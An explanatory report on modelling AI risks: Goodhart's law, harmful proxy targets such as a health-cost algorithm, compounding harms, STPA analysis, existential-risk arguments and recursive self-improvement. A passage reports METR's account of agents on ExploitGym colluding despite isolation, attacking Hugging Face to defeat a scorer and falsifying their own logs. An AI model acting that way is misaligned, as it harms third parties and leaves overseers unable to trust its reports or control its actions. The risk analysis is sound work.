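In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, remarked that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people try to use it for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. Most people now know it as the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

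Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms. The control-room examples are invented.

- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus some noise, so choosing the highest score also selects for luck. Suppose a vendor tries 50 versions of the assistant for a week and picks the one that scores 3 points above average. If real quality and luck vary equally between versions, its expected real advantage is only 1.5 points. Every inexact measure has this problem.
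- Extremal: very high scores lie outside the range in which anyone observed the link between proxy and goal. Closing 25 alarms an hour may be a sign of better diagnosis than closing 20, but at 100 an hour operators are not reading them.
- Causal: someone changes the measure without changing the goal. If the assistant splits each alarm into three and closes all three, the count triples and the pumps are no safer.
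- Adversarial: someone with different aims exploits the measure. An operator whose bonus depends on closed alarms may close them in batches at the end of a shift.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that the extremal form of Goodhart's law is harder to anticipate than the regressional form, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation gets stronger. A trial with weak optimisation may therefore not reveal the problem.

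In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which further optimisation of a measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how the gap between measure and goal is distributed. If very large gaps are fairly common (a long-tailed distribution), the highest scores tend to come from cases where the measure is badly wrong, and pursuing them can harm the goal. An assessor should therefore check the largest gap between measure and goal as well as the average gap.

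### An assistant tuned to close alarms

Suppose the largest vendor, which supplies 45 of the control rooms that use model A, tunes its assistant to maximise the number of alarms each operator closes per hour. After each round of tuning, the vendor replays 100,000 old alarms, of which 100 came from serious faults. A serious alarm counts as missed if the operator closes it on the assistant's advice without sending anyone to look. The figures are invented.

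| Version | Alarms closed per hour | Serious alarms missed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 20 | 8 |
| First round | 30 | 5 |
| Second round | 45 | 9 |
| Third round | 60 | 20 |

In the first round, the assistant starts to group duplicate alarms. Operators save time and use some of it to examine the rest, so speed and safety both improve. By the second round, few duplicates remain. The alarms that take longest to check now hold the score down, and these include most of the serious ones. If an ordinary alarm takes a minute to check and a serious one takes an hour, an operator who skips one serious alarm can close 60 ordinary ones in the same time.

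In a control room that handles 500 alarms a day, tuning cuts the operators' total time on alarms from 25 hours to just over 8 by the end of the third round, which would probably please the utilities.

For every serious fault that a repair crew finds, the utility can check whether an operator had already closed an alarm about it. The share of faults with a closed alarm rises from 5 per cent after the first round to 20 per cent after the third, and 100 faults are enough to see the difference. Having an engineer re-examine a random sample of closed alarms is far less efficient. Even with the third version, only 20 of the 100,000 alarms are missed serious ones, so a sample of 1,000 would most likely contain none.

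Adding points for good outcomes may not solve the problem if the vendor also rewards intermediate steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a slight reward for an intermediate step can lead a system to stay at that step and never pursue the final goal. Suppose the assistant earns 100 points for a confirmed repair, which takes 40 hours, and 5 points for an acknowledged alarm, which takes one hour. Repairs then earn 2.5 points an hour and acknowledgements earn 5, so the assistant scores highest by acknowledging alarms all day.

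### When leaving something out must end badly

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which an incomplete objective is certain to cause harm eventually. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but the system's objective includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. The system keeps increasing the value of its objective for as long as it can, and nobody changes the objective.

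Their example is a content recommender whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective because the other two are harder to measure. The table shows this example worked out from an invented starting point, assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

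| Stage | Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy score | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6.8 | 4 | 17.6 |
| Best point for the designers | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest proxy score | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, the proxy rises throughout, while true utility rises and then falls below its starting level. They found that this eventually happens with any choice of two attributes.

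Their general theorem has two main conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when further increases in an attribute add less value or require giving up more of the others. Second, at least one attribute missing from the objective must be able to fall very low. If both conditions hold, true utility eventually drops below any chosen level, whatever method the system uses to optimise. In the table, the floor at zero limits the loss.

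The theorem describes where unlimited optimisation leads, but not how soon. Real vendors stop tuning, change their targets and work with systems that have some waste to remove, such as the duplicate alarms. A vendor that abandoned its speed target would lose the benefit of the first round. In practice, it is hard to recognise the best point to stop, and doing so requires some measurement of the attributes that the objective leaves out.

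Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse two remedies. The first is to have the system hold every unmentioned attribute constant, so that a suitably designed proxy increases only when true utility does. This is hard when there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. The second is to revise the objective regularly, so that it always contains what people currently care about most. This guarantees improvement only if the system does not waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to react.

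### Health costs as a proxy for health needs

The best-documented case of a harmful proxy comes from American healthcare. Hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that provide extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, such algorithms score about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) draws on one widely used algorithm's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, together with their medical records and costs.

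The algorithm did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more to treat. Its predictions were accurate for both Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995.

At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Among patients at the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified people for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Yet their care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made care harder to get even for insured patients, and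 that discrimination or lower trust in doctors may have contributed. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated the needs of people who received less care.

The researchers then simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the threshold. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' actual health that year, which no algorithm could know in advance, so a better algorithm might not achieve the full increase.

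A more realistic test was to train new algorithms on the same kind of data, each with a different target. The table shows the 3 per cent of patients that each algorithm ranked highest.

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of patients who were Black | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
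| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

All three targets were defensible, and the algorithms performed fairly similarly on the usual measures of accuracy. Yet the share of Black patients almost doubled from one target to another. Doctors, who made most of the final decisions, corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 per cent in a simulation that chose at random among patients with similar scores.

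The manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. When Obermeyer and colleagues and the manufacturer replaced cost as the target with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Because they kept the patients, inputs and training process the same, the reduction is good evidence that the target had caused most of the bias. An auditor who checked only how accurately the algorithm predicted its target would have passed the algorithm despite this bias.

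### What engagement ranking does to users

Social media companies rank posts partly by predicting which ones a user will click on, share or linger over. This engagement is a proxy for what people want to see. Whether the proxy departs from users' wishes is a separate question from whether that departure damages society, though the two are easy to confuse.

The evidence on users' wishes is fairly strong. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown each user, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from.

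Tweets from the engagement feed expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24), and they made users feel worse about that side (0.17). Users did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm selected, even though earlier experiments at Twitter had shown that the algorithm increased time spent on the platform. When the researchers instead ranked tweets by what users said they valued, which is also a proxy, anger and hostility fell, but users may have seen more content that agreed with their views.

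The case for lasting social harm is weaker. Milli and colleagues measured reactions to individual tweets, and people can be briefly annoyed without changing their politics. In a much larger experiment, published in 2023, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Meta to move samples of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months during the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers found no significant change in political polarisation. Later studies, recounted by Milli and colleagues, also weakened an early theory that YouTube's recommendations drew people into extremism. They found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites.

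The Meta experiment cannot settle whether the engagement algorithm increases polarisation, because it changed the feeds of only a small share of users while everyone else kept posting for an audience that the algorithm selected. Changing the algorithm for a whole country might have a different effect. A threat model could reasonably record the gap between engagement and what users want as established, and polarisation as a possible consequence of unknown size.

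### When the system can study its own score

A recommender raises its score by choosing among existing posts. A more capable system may also be able to interfere with the scoring. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied language models tuned to get high scores from a second model that rated their answers. The researchers did not expect deliberate manipulation of the scores, because their models were not powerful enough, but they warned that their results might not hold for models capable of it.

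In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a string of data, called a flag, as proof. The flag is a proxy for having exploited the flaw. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, so agents could not pass them legitimately. A number of the agents went on to break into Hugging Face's systems.

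*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes what two METR staff members and a contractor found in six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents, a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched, exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them took part in an attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked rather than stealing answers.

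The agents had found a way to produce the flags within hours. But their written reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to read the record of each run and reject any flag obtained by an unintended route, and they put most of their joint effort into defeating this check. OpenAI had not built such a check, and METR believes the flags alone would have earned a pass. To predict how a capable system will exploit a score, an evaluator must consider both the scoring rule and what the system is likely to assume about the scoring.

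Pursuing a high score does not explain everything the agents did. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and some joined the attack after recognising that it was out of scope and unethical. METR did not investigate how training had produced this behaviour. Its evidence is also limited because the investigators relied heavily on often unreliable AI tools to analyse more than a thousand very long records, and because OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says the removals did not affect its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

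The agents also falsified entries in about 7 per cent of the records that METR examined. The falsified entries it found were small tests, but METR could not rule out better-hidden ones. A company that checks an agent's score against the agent's own logs may therefore need a second source that the agent cannot alter.

### Four questions for an audit

Barrett and colleagues listed mis-specified goals among their catastrophic-risk factors in 2022, but they left ways of measuring how well a system's behaviour matches its designers' goals to a list of ideas for later versions. A team can make a start with four questions:

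| Question | Alarm assistant | Health-cost algorithm | Agents on ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| What has the developer specified? | Alarms closed per hour | Next year's medical costs | A passing score |
| What would perverse optimisation look like? | Advising operators to close the alarms that take longest to check | Directing extra care to people who already receive plenty | Deceiving the scorer instead of doing the task |
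| Who would notice? | Repair crews, if someone compares their reports with the alarm log | Researchers with access to both health and cost records | People reading the records, or the company under attack |
| After how long? | Weeks, when a pump fails | Years: the data began in 2013 and the study appeared in 2019 | About two days, when Hugging Face cut off access |

Someone who did not choose the target should answer the second question, since the person who chose it will tend to think of ways it works. The team can describe the easiest way to double the score. If that method would not help the people the system is meant to serve, it is a scenario for the risk register.

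A security threat model leaves out these questions because analysts take the system's purpose as given and look for ways someone could make the system depart from it. The health-cost algorithm did exactly what its developers had specified, using genuine data, for authorised users. A badly chosen target is also harder to notice through monitoring, because it makes the most closely watched figure look better, whereas attacks and breakdowns usually make some figure look worse. For ExploitGym, security reviewers could have identified the risk of a break-in, but would have had no particular reason to ask what an agent would do with a task it could not pass honestly.

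The fourth answer should determine how often the developer changes the system. If a missed alarm leads to a pump failure three weeks later on average, and the vendor receives repair reports once a month, the vendor could take seven weeks to learn of a problem. If it released a new version every week, it would have released seven more by then, each tuned further in the same direction.

The vendor could instead give each new version to six control rooms and leave the other 39 on the old one until the repair reports arrive. Each room gets 500 alarms a day, and one in 1,000 is serious, so the six would have about 90 serious alarms a month. A version that missed 5 per cent of these would miss four or five, and one that missed 20 per cent would miss 18. The vendor would see the difference after a month of alarms plus the few weeks it takes for the failures to appear.

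## Modelling harms that accumulate or reinforce one another

When the alarm assistant misses a serious alarm, a pump fails within weeks, and the vendor can trace the failure to a particular version. Other harms take years to appear or do damage only when combined with others. A team will underestimate both kinds if it scores each threat separately and counts only the harm expected in the next twelve months.

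### Adding time to the model

To model an accrued risk, the team has to state how long the system will be in service. If bad advice has a 0.5 per cent chance of blacking out a city in any one year, and the utilities keep the assistant for 20 years, the chance of at least one blackout is 1 − 0.995<sup>20</sup>, or about 9.5 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the yearly chance of a blackout stays constant. If it grows by a tenth each year because operators are getting out of practice, it reaches about 3 per cent in the twentieth year, and the chance over the whole period rises to about 25 per cent. The accident record would barely distinguish the two cases, because the chance of twenty years without a blackout is 90 per cent under the constant rate and 75 per cent under the rising one. A team that wants to know which rate applies therefore has to measure the operators' skill directly.

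Modelling a harm that accumulates requires tracking its total over time. Suppose a utility's maintenance backlog grows by ten hours a week, and its equipment becomes unsafe when the backlog reaches 2,600 hours. That takes five years, but every weekly report shows the same ten-hour increase, and no single week could serve as the initiating event of an event tree. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, rejected fault trees and event trees partly for this reason when they studied how an AI company might gradually lose control of its own coding agents.

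### Harms that are worse together

For a compounding harm, the team has to estimate the effects of factors in combination. The invented figures below show how many of every 100 serious alarms a control room misses.

| | Assistant working | Assistant down |
|---|---|---|
| Operators in practice | 5 | 10 |
| Operators out of practice | 5 | 30 |

An outage alone adds five missed alarms, and the loss of skill alone adds none. A team that scored them separately and added the results would expect five extra misses, but together they cause 25. A risk register with 30 entries contains 435 pairs, which is too many to examine closely, so the team could start with threats that weaken a safeguard against another threat, as the loss of skill does here.

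The damage can also feed back into its cause. After a bad outage, managers may conclude that people are the weak point and buy a version of the assistant that handles more alarms. Operators then get even less practice, and the next outage is worse.

### Finding loops with a diagram

A causal-loop diagram shows how quantities raise or lower one another. The team first lists the quantities, such as operators' skill, then draws an arrow from one to another wherever a change in the first causes a change in the second. *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk* (Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues, 2025) marks an arrow with a plus sign if the two quantities change in the same direction and a minus sign if they change in opposite directions.

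| Arrow | Sign | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance on the assistant → operators' skill | − | Operators diagnose fewer alarms themselves. |
| Operators' skill → damage from an outage | − | Skilled operators catch more faults while the assistant is down. |
| Damage from an outage → pressure to automate | + | Managers blame human error. |
| Pressure to automate → reliance on the assistant | + | The utility buys a version that handles more alarms. |

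The team then follows the arrows all the way around the loop and counts the minus signs. The loop is self-reinforcing if the number is even, because the reversals cancel out, and self-correcting if it is odd. This loop has two minus signs, so an increase in reliance leads to a further increase.

The same diagram may contain a self-correcting loop. Damage from an outage could lead managers to hold more drills (plus), drills improve skill (plus), and skill reduces damage (minus). The signs do not show which loop is stronger, and Arnscheidt and colleagues note that the strength of feedbacks can change over time.

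As a rough calculation, suppose that handing another 10 per cent of alarms to the assistant makes unaided operators miss four more serious alarms in 100, and that managers respond to each extra miss by handing over another 1.5 per cent. The initial increase of 10 points leads to a further increase of 6, then 3.6, and so on, for a total of 10 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or 25 points. If managers handed over 2.5 per cent for each miss, every round would add another 10 points until the assistant handled everything. If they took back 1 per cent for each miss, the total increase would settle at about 7 points. Operators lose skill at the same rate in all three cases, and only the managers' response differs. The team should therefore find out how managers have reacted to past outages before it refines any other number.

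### Finding missing controls with STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for ways in which the people and machines that control a process could make it unsafe, even if every part works as designed. Engineers use it in aviation, rail and car-making. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages, which a utility could apply as follows:

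1. Define the losses and the hazards. One loss is that people die because power or water fails. A hazard is a state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as operators being unable to diagnose serious alarms without the assistant. Reversing the hazard gives a safety constraint: operators must always be able to diagnose serious alarms unaided.
2. Draw the control structure, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. Managers decide on training and on how far staff rely on the assistant. Operators control the pumps and switches, and the assistant advises them. Managers receive figures on how quickly operators close alarms, but nothing about how operators perform alone.
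3. List the unsafe control actions. For each command, the team asks whether it could cause a hazard if someone fails to give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong duration.
4. Work out the loss scenarios, which explain why someone would act unsafely.

The third stage produces several entries for a single command, in this case a manager's order to hold a drill with the assistant switched off:

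| How the order could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | The control room holds no drills for two years. |
| Given | The drill distracts operators from real alarms during a storm. |
| Wrong time | The first drill takes place after the most experienced operators have retired. |
| Wrong duration | The drill ends after 20 minutes, before any difficult alarms appear. |

In the fourth stage, the team might find that managers cancel drills because closing times look excellent and every drill makes those times worse. This is sensible when closing times are the only information they have. A monthly score for unaided performance would show them what closing times leave out.

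An ordinary list of threats would probably include "assistant outage" and "operator error", but neither entry would lead the team to the cancelled drills. The causal-loop diagram shows why the harm could grow, and STPA identifies who could stop it and what they would need to know. STPA takes a lot of work. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers spent five months part-time analysing a service's reliability. They found defects that, if corrected earlier, would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

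### STPA applied to advanced AI

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) includes STPA among the established tools that developers could adapt to advanced AI. Few worked examples exist so far. In one, Mylius analysed an AI research agent that might leak its developer's code, starting from 18 hazards and examining four unsafe control actions in detail.

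Carlucci and colleagues studied a generic AI company whose engineers use a coding agent, reconstructing its safeguards from public documents. One hazard they identify is that safeguards no longer match what the model can do. An unsafe control action that leads to this hazard is ordering the agent to stop after it has done the damage. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because the monitoring signal may wait in a queue or the approval procedure may take too long. Anthropic and OpenAI both describe reviewing their agents' sessions after the sessions end, so a warning could arrive when the code is already in use.

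STPA examines the controls as designers intended them. Carlucci and colleagues added the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to see how sound controls might weaken over time. FRAM examines what happens when several parts of a job vary within their normal range at the same time. One pattern they found was correlated drift, in which staff gradually grant more exceptions to the rules, delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review more code without extra reviewers, all over several months. Each change is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressure for speed, so safeguards that should back one another up weaken together. The utilities could drift in the same way if they postponed drills, raised alarm thresholds and cut night staff in the same year.

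These results are candidate problems that a company should check. Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data, did not confirm that any pattern occurs in practice, and declined to rank them by likelihood or severity. They used language models to suggest some of the scenarios, which may have affected which ones they considered. FRAM also assumes that people and systems are doing their best, so it does not fit an agent deliberately evading its monitors.

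### Catastrophe without a decisive event

Several researchers argue that slow, interacting harms could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Most earlier arguments about AI involved one decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) proposes an "accumulative" alternative, in which smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

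She divides this into four steps. A disturbance starts somewhere, spreads through connected systems, grows as the effects amplify one another, and pushes the whole system past a threshold. Her example is set in 2040, after years of AI-driven manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic upheaval and violations of rights. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust official information riot, governments cannot cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

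The illustration is more dramatic than the hypothesis requires. The trigger is an attack on three continents' power grids, and by then automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. The story better supports the idea that earlier damage could worsen the effects of a huge attack than the idea that small harms could bring down a civilisation by themselves.

*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) divides a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm, these harms will interact so that their combined effect is much greater than the sum of their separate effects, and the combined effect will cause or amount to an existential catastrophe. Bales assumes that power initially remains spread among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues its goals without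 limit, so the argument doesn't start from a superintelligent machine.

For the second claim, Bales describes four ways some harms could reduce society's ability to deal with the rest. The examples from the utilities are invented.

- Unemployment and inequality undermine the social contract, and unrest weakens the state. Striking repair crews might leave faults unrepaired.
- Repeated emergencies exhaust institutions. A regulator that is investigating ten cyberattacks has no staff left to inspect control rooms.
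- Wealthy people can protect themselves and so have less reason to act. Households with private generators may not press for a more reliable grid.
- Disinformation makes it harder to agree on what is wrong. Residents may ignore a genuine warning to boil their water.

From there, Bales sees three routes to catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain extreme power and use AI surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep it. Competition could push organisations to hand so many decisions to AI systems that these systems effectively run society, in pursuit of narrow interests or poor proxies. Or AI systems could take over because society had become too weak to resist them.

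Bales argues only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate, not that it is inevitable or even more likely than not. He also says he has not established that the risk calls for mitigation. He deliberately concentrates on interactions that make things worse, but acknowledges that some would help. For instance, a dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that prevents other harms.

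Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, sets out such arguments as pathways from a hazard through an event to a consequence. In the pathway for gradual loss of control, the hazard is AI with general capabilities, the event is that it displaces human labour, and the consequence is that people lose their autonomy and cannot afford to meet basic needs. Writing out a pathway shows where someone could intervene. Because people want capable AI, Chin expects most safeguards to come later in the pathway, such as measures to ensure that displaced workers can still support themselves. Chin gives only one scenario for each risk and no probabilities, and suggests STPA for risks with non-linear causes.

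### From disruption to a permanent endpoint

Long chains of events are hard to assess because small differences in the probability estimated for each step greatly change the result. Sienicki and Sienicki outline a chain with six transitions between a hazardous use of AI and a permanent catastrophe. To use invented figures, if each transition had a 20 per cent chance, the chance of the whole chain would be about 1 in 16,000. At 50 per cent each, it would be 1 in 64, and at 80 per cent, about 1 in 4. An expert could defend any of these guesses for most of the steps.

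As in an event tree, each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps. If the first failure weakens the institutions that would stop the later ones, the chances might be 50 per cent for the first transition and 80 per cent for each of the other five. The probability of the whole chain is about 16 per cent, roughly ten times what it would be if every transition had a 50 per cent chance. Touzet and colleagues note that published estimates of AI risk tend to overlook such dependence. There may also be several routes to the same outcome, so the outcome can be likely overall even if one chain has a low probability.

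Feedback loops can also correct themselves. Chin compares gradual loss of control to the Flash Crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from American share values before prices rebounded within half an hour. The crash shows that years of gradual automation can end in a sudden failure, but it is poor evidence that such a failure would last. Kasirzadeh argues that repeated disruptions could use up a society's capacity to correct itself. That could happen, but she leaves testing how such feedbacks interact to future simulations.

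Another objection is that anyone predicting catastrophe has to specify the outcome and explain why prevention, adaptation and recovery would all fail. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose any realistic means of regaining influence over their future. Evidence of severe disruption is not enough to show that any of these would follow. People live in so many places and circumstances that even an unprecedented disaster would not automatically kill everyone.

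Kasirzadeh's scenario does not fully meet this standard. She considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed. Interconnection explains why a crisis would spread, but not why the damage would last. The pandemic ended, and most of the systems it disrupted recovered. Bales's route through concentrated power comes closer, because the people in control could use AI to prevent anyone from removing them. It still needs evidence that such control would last for generations.

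The utilities' loop falls well short of any of these endpoints. Even if every operator lost the ability to work unaided, the utilities could retrain them in a year or two, as long as they still had experienced instructors and working manual controls. The model should therefore record when the last instructors retire and when the utilities plan to remove the old alarm panels, because recovery becomes much slower after that.

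### Building resilience instead of predicting scenarios

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can predict such scenarios well enough to base policy on them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments' main approach to catastrophic risk should be resilience, which means preparing to limit and recover from harm of any kind. They also argue that restricting powerful AI to a few companies would make society more fragile, partly by creating single points of failure. For the utilities, a resilient policy would include drills, working manual controls and models from several suppliers. These would help in a cyberattack, a faulty update or a cold spell, and nobody would need to estimate which is most likely.

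Resilience is a good answer to the problem of long chains, since a drill is worth holding whether the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 4 or 1 in 16,000. But it still requires scenarios, because a utility has to decide which failures to practise for and which shared causes of failure its backups must survive. Recovery also does not help with a harm that is permanent from the start.

Bales's argument also suggests that interacting harms wear down the competent institutions, trusted information and spare capacity that resilience depends on. In the control rooms, resilience comes mainly from operators' skill, which gradually erodes as they rely on the assistant. A utility that counted its operators as a safeguard in the first year and never tested them again could overestimate its protection for a decade.

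The two approaches overlap considerably in practice. Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies monitor individual sectors and share data on emerging risks, much as financial regulators do. That would also help a government interested in resilience but not in existential scenarios.

### Evidence that a loop is operating

A regulator would need evidence for every arrow in the utilities' loop to show that it exists. Researchers have begun to measure the effect of AI assistance on skill. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, examined four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom experienced doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before the centres adopted AI to 22.4 per cent afterwards.

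The fall is large enough to matter, and it happened within months. However, the study was observational, and the centres did many more examinations in the later period, so a heavier workload may explain part of the decline. The study also measured only the effect of reliance on skill, without testing whether worse unaided performance led the centres to use more AI.

People who learn with AI may never acquire the skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly a thousand Turkish secondary-school students. Those who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than a control group, but scored 17 per cent lower in an exam without the chatbot. A version that gave hints designed by teachers largely avoided the loss. Vendors could similarly have the assistant ask for an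 operator's diagnosis before showing its own, which might weaken the loop while keeping the assistant.

The regulator could test the remaining arrows at the 120 utilities that use model A. It could choose 60 at random to hold a monthly drill without the assistant. After a year, it could present operators at all 120 with the same 20 serious alarms, taken from past records. If operators missed 10 per cent of the alarms at utilities with drills and 16 per cent at the others, the difference would be more than four times its standard error, before allowing for differences between control rooms. The trial would show whether drills preserve skill, but not how managers react when skill fails.

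An outage of the cloud region that serves models A and B would provide evidence about how managers respond to losing their assistants. It would disable the assistants at 170 utilities and leave the 30 on model C working, for reasons unrelated to how well any utility trains its staff. If the 170 utilities then handed more alarms to their assistants than the other 30 did, the outage would have increased the pressure to automate. If they instead bought radios and held more drills, the self-correcting loop would have been stronger. The regulator should record each utility's staffing, drills and level of automation before any outage, because managers may misremember their earlier plans afterwards.

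## Including recursive self-improvement

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help develop more capable AI systems, which then contribute more to further development. This speeds up AI progress but harms nobody directly, whereas most entries in a threat model describe a way that an AI system could cause harm. Barrett and colleagues included it among their catastrophic-risk factors. It matters because most of the other estimates assume something about what AI can do, and faster progress makes those assumptions out of date sooner.

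In the event tree for a faulty update to model A, for example, the 0.2 faulty updates a year might come from a supplier that releases two versions a year, one in ten of them faulty. If AI helps the supplier release six versions a year of the same quality, the rate rises to 0.6. The worst branch, in which nobody notices the fault before a storm, then has a frequency of 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.09 a year. That is about once in 11 years instead of once in 33, even though nothing has changed in the control rooms.

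### Assistance, automation and acceleration

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for quite different things. Two researchers at METR (2026) note that some people apply it to any feedback from a model's capabilities to the next model, while others reserve it for fully autonomous development or for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. A threat model should keep three situations apart:

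- **AI assists research.** People choose the questions and judge the results, and AI writes code or runs experiments for them.
- **AI automates research.** Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers, on its own and at the same cost. Companies might still employ people, for instance because regulators require it.
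- **Progress accelerates by itself.** AI is enough to make capabilities improve faster and faster, even if the number of researchers and computers stays the same.

Automating AI research does not guarantee that progress will accelerate, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues show that the increasing difficulty of finding improvements might prevent one.

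### The growth model

The standard model comes from the economist Charles Jones, who published it in 1995 to describe innovation in general. When applied to AI, S is the level of software, which doubles when developers need only half as much computing power to reach the same capability. R is research effort. The growth rate of S is proportional to:

R<sup>λ</sup> × S<sup>−β</sup>

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, partly because some duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta, unrelated to the beta factor for shared failures) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, the growth rate falls by 29 per cent each time the software doubles.

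Now suppose AI supplies all the effort. Each time S doubles, the same computers can do twice as much research, so R doubles too. The growth rate is then proportional to S<sup>λ−β</sup>, which rises with S only if λ/β is greater than 1. Each doubling takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.6, β = 0.75 |
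|---|---|---|
| λ/β | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | About 7% shorter | About 11% longer |
| Second doubling | 11.2 months | 13.3 months |
| Tenth doubling | 6.4 months | 30.6 months |
| Ten doublings in total | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |

In the accelerating case, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within about 15 years. That is physically impossible, so λ or β would have to change before then. The two cases also look very similar at first. After two years, an observer who could measure a doubling only to within two months would have trouble telling them apart.

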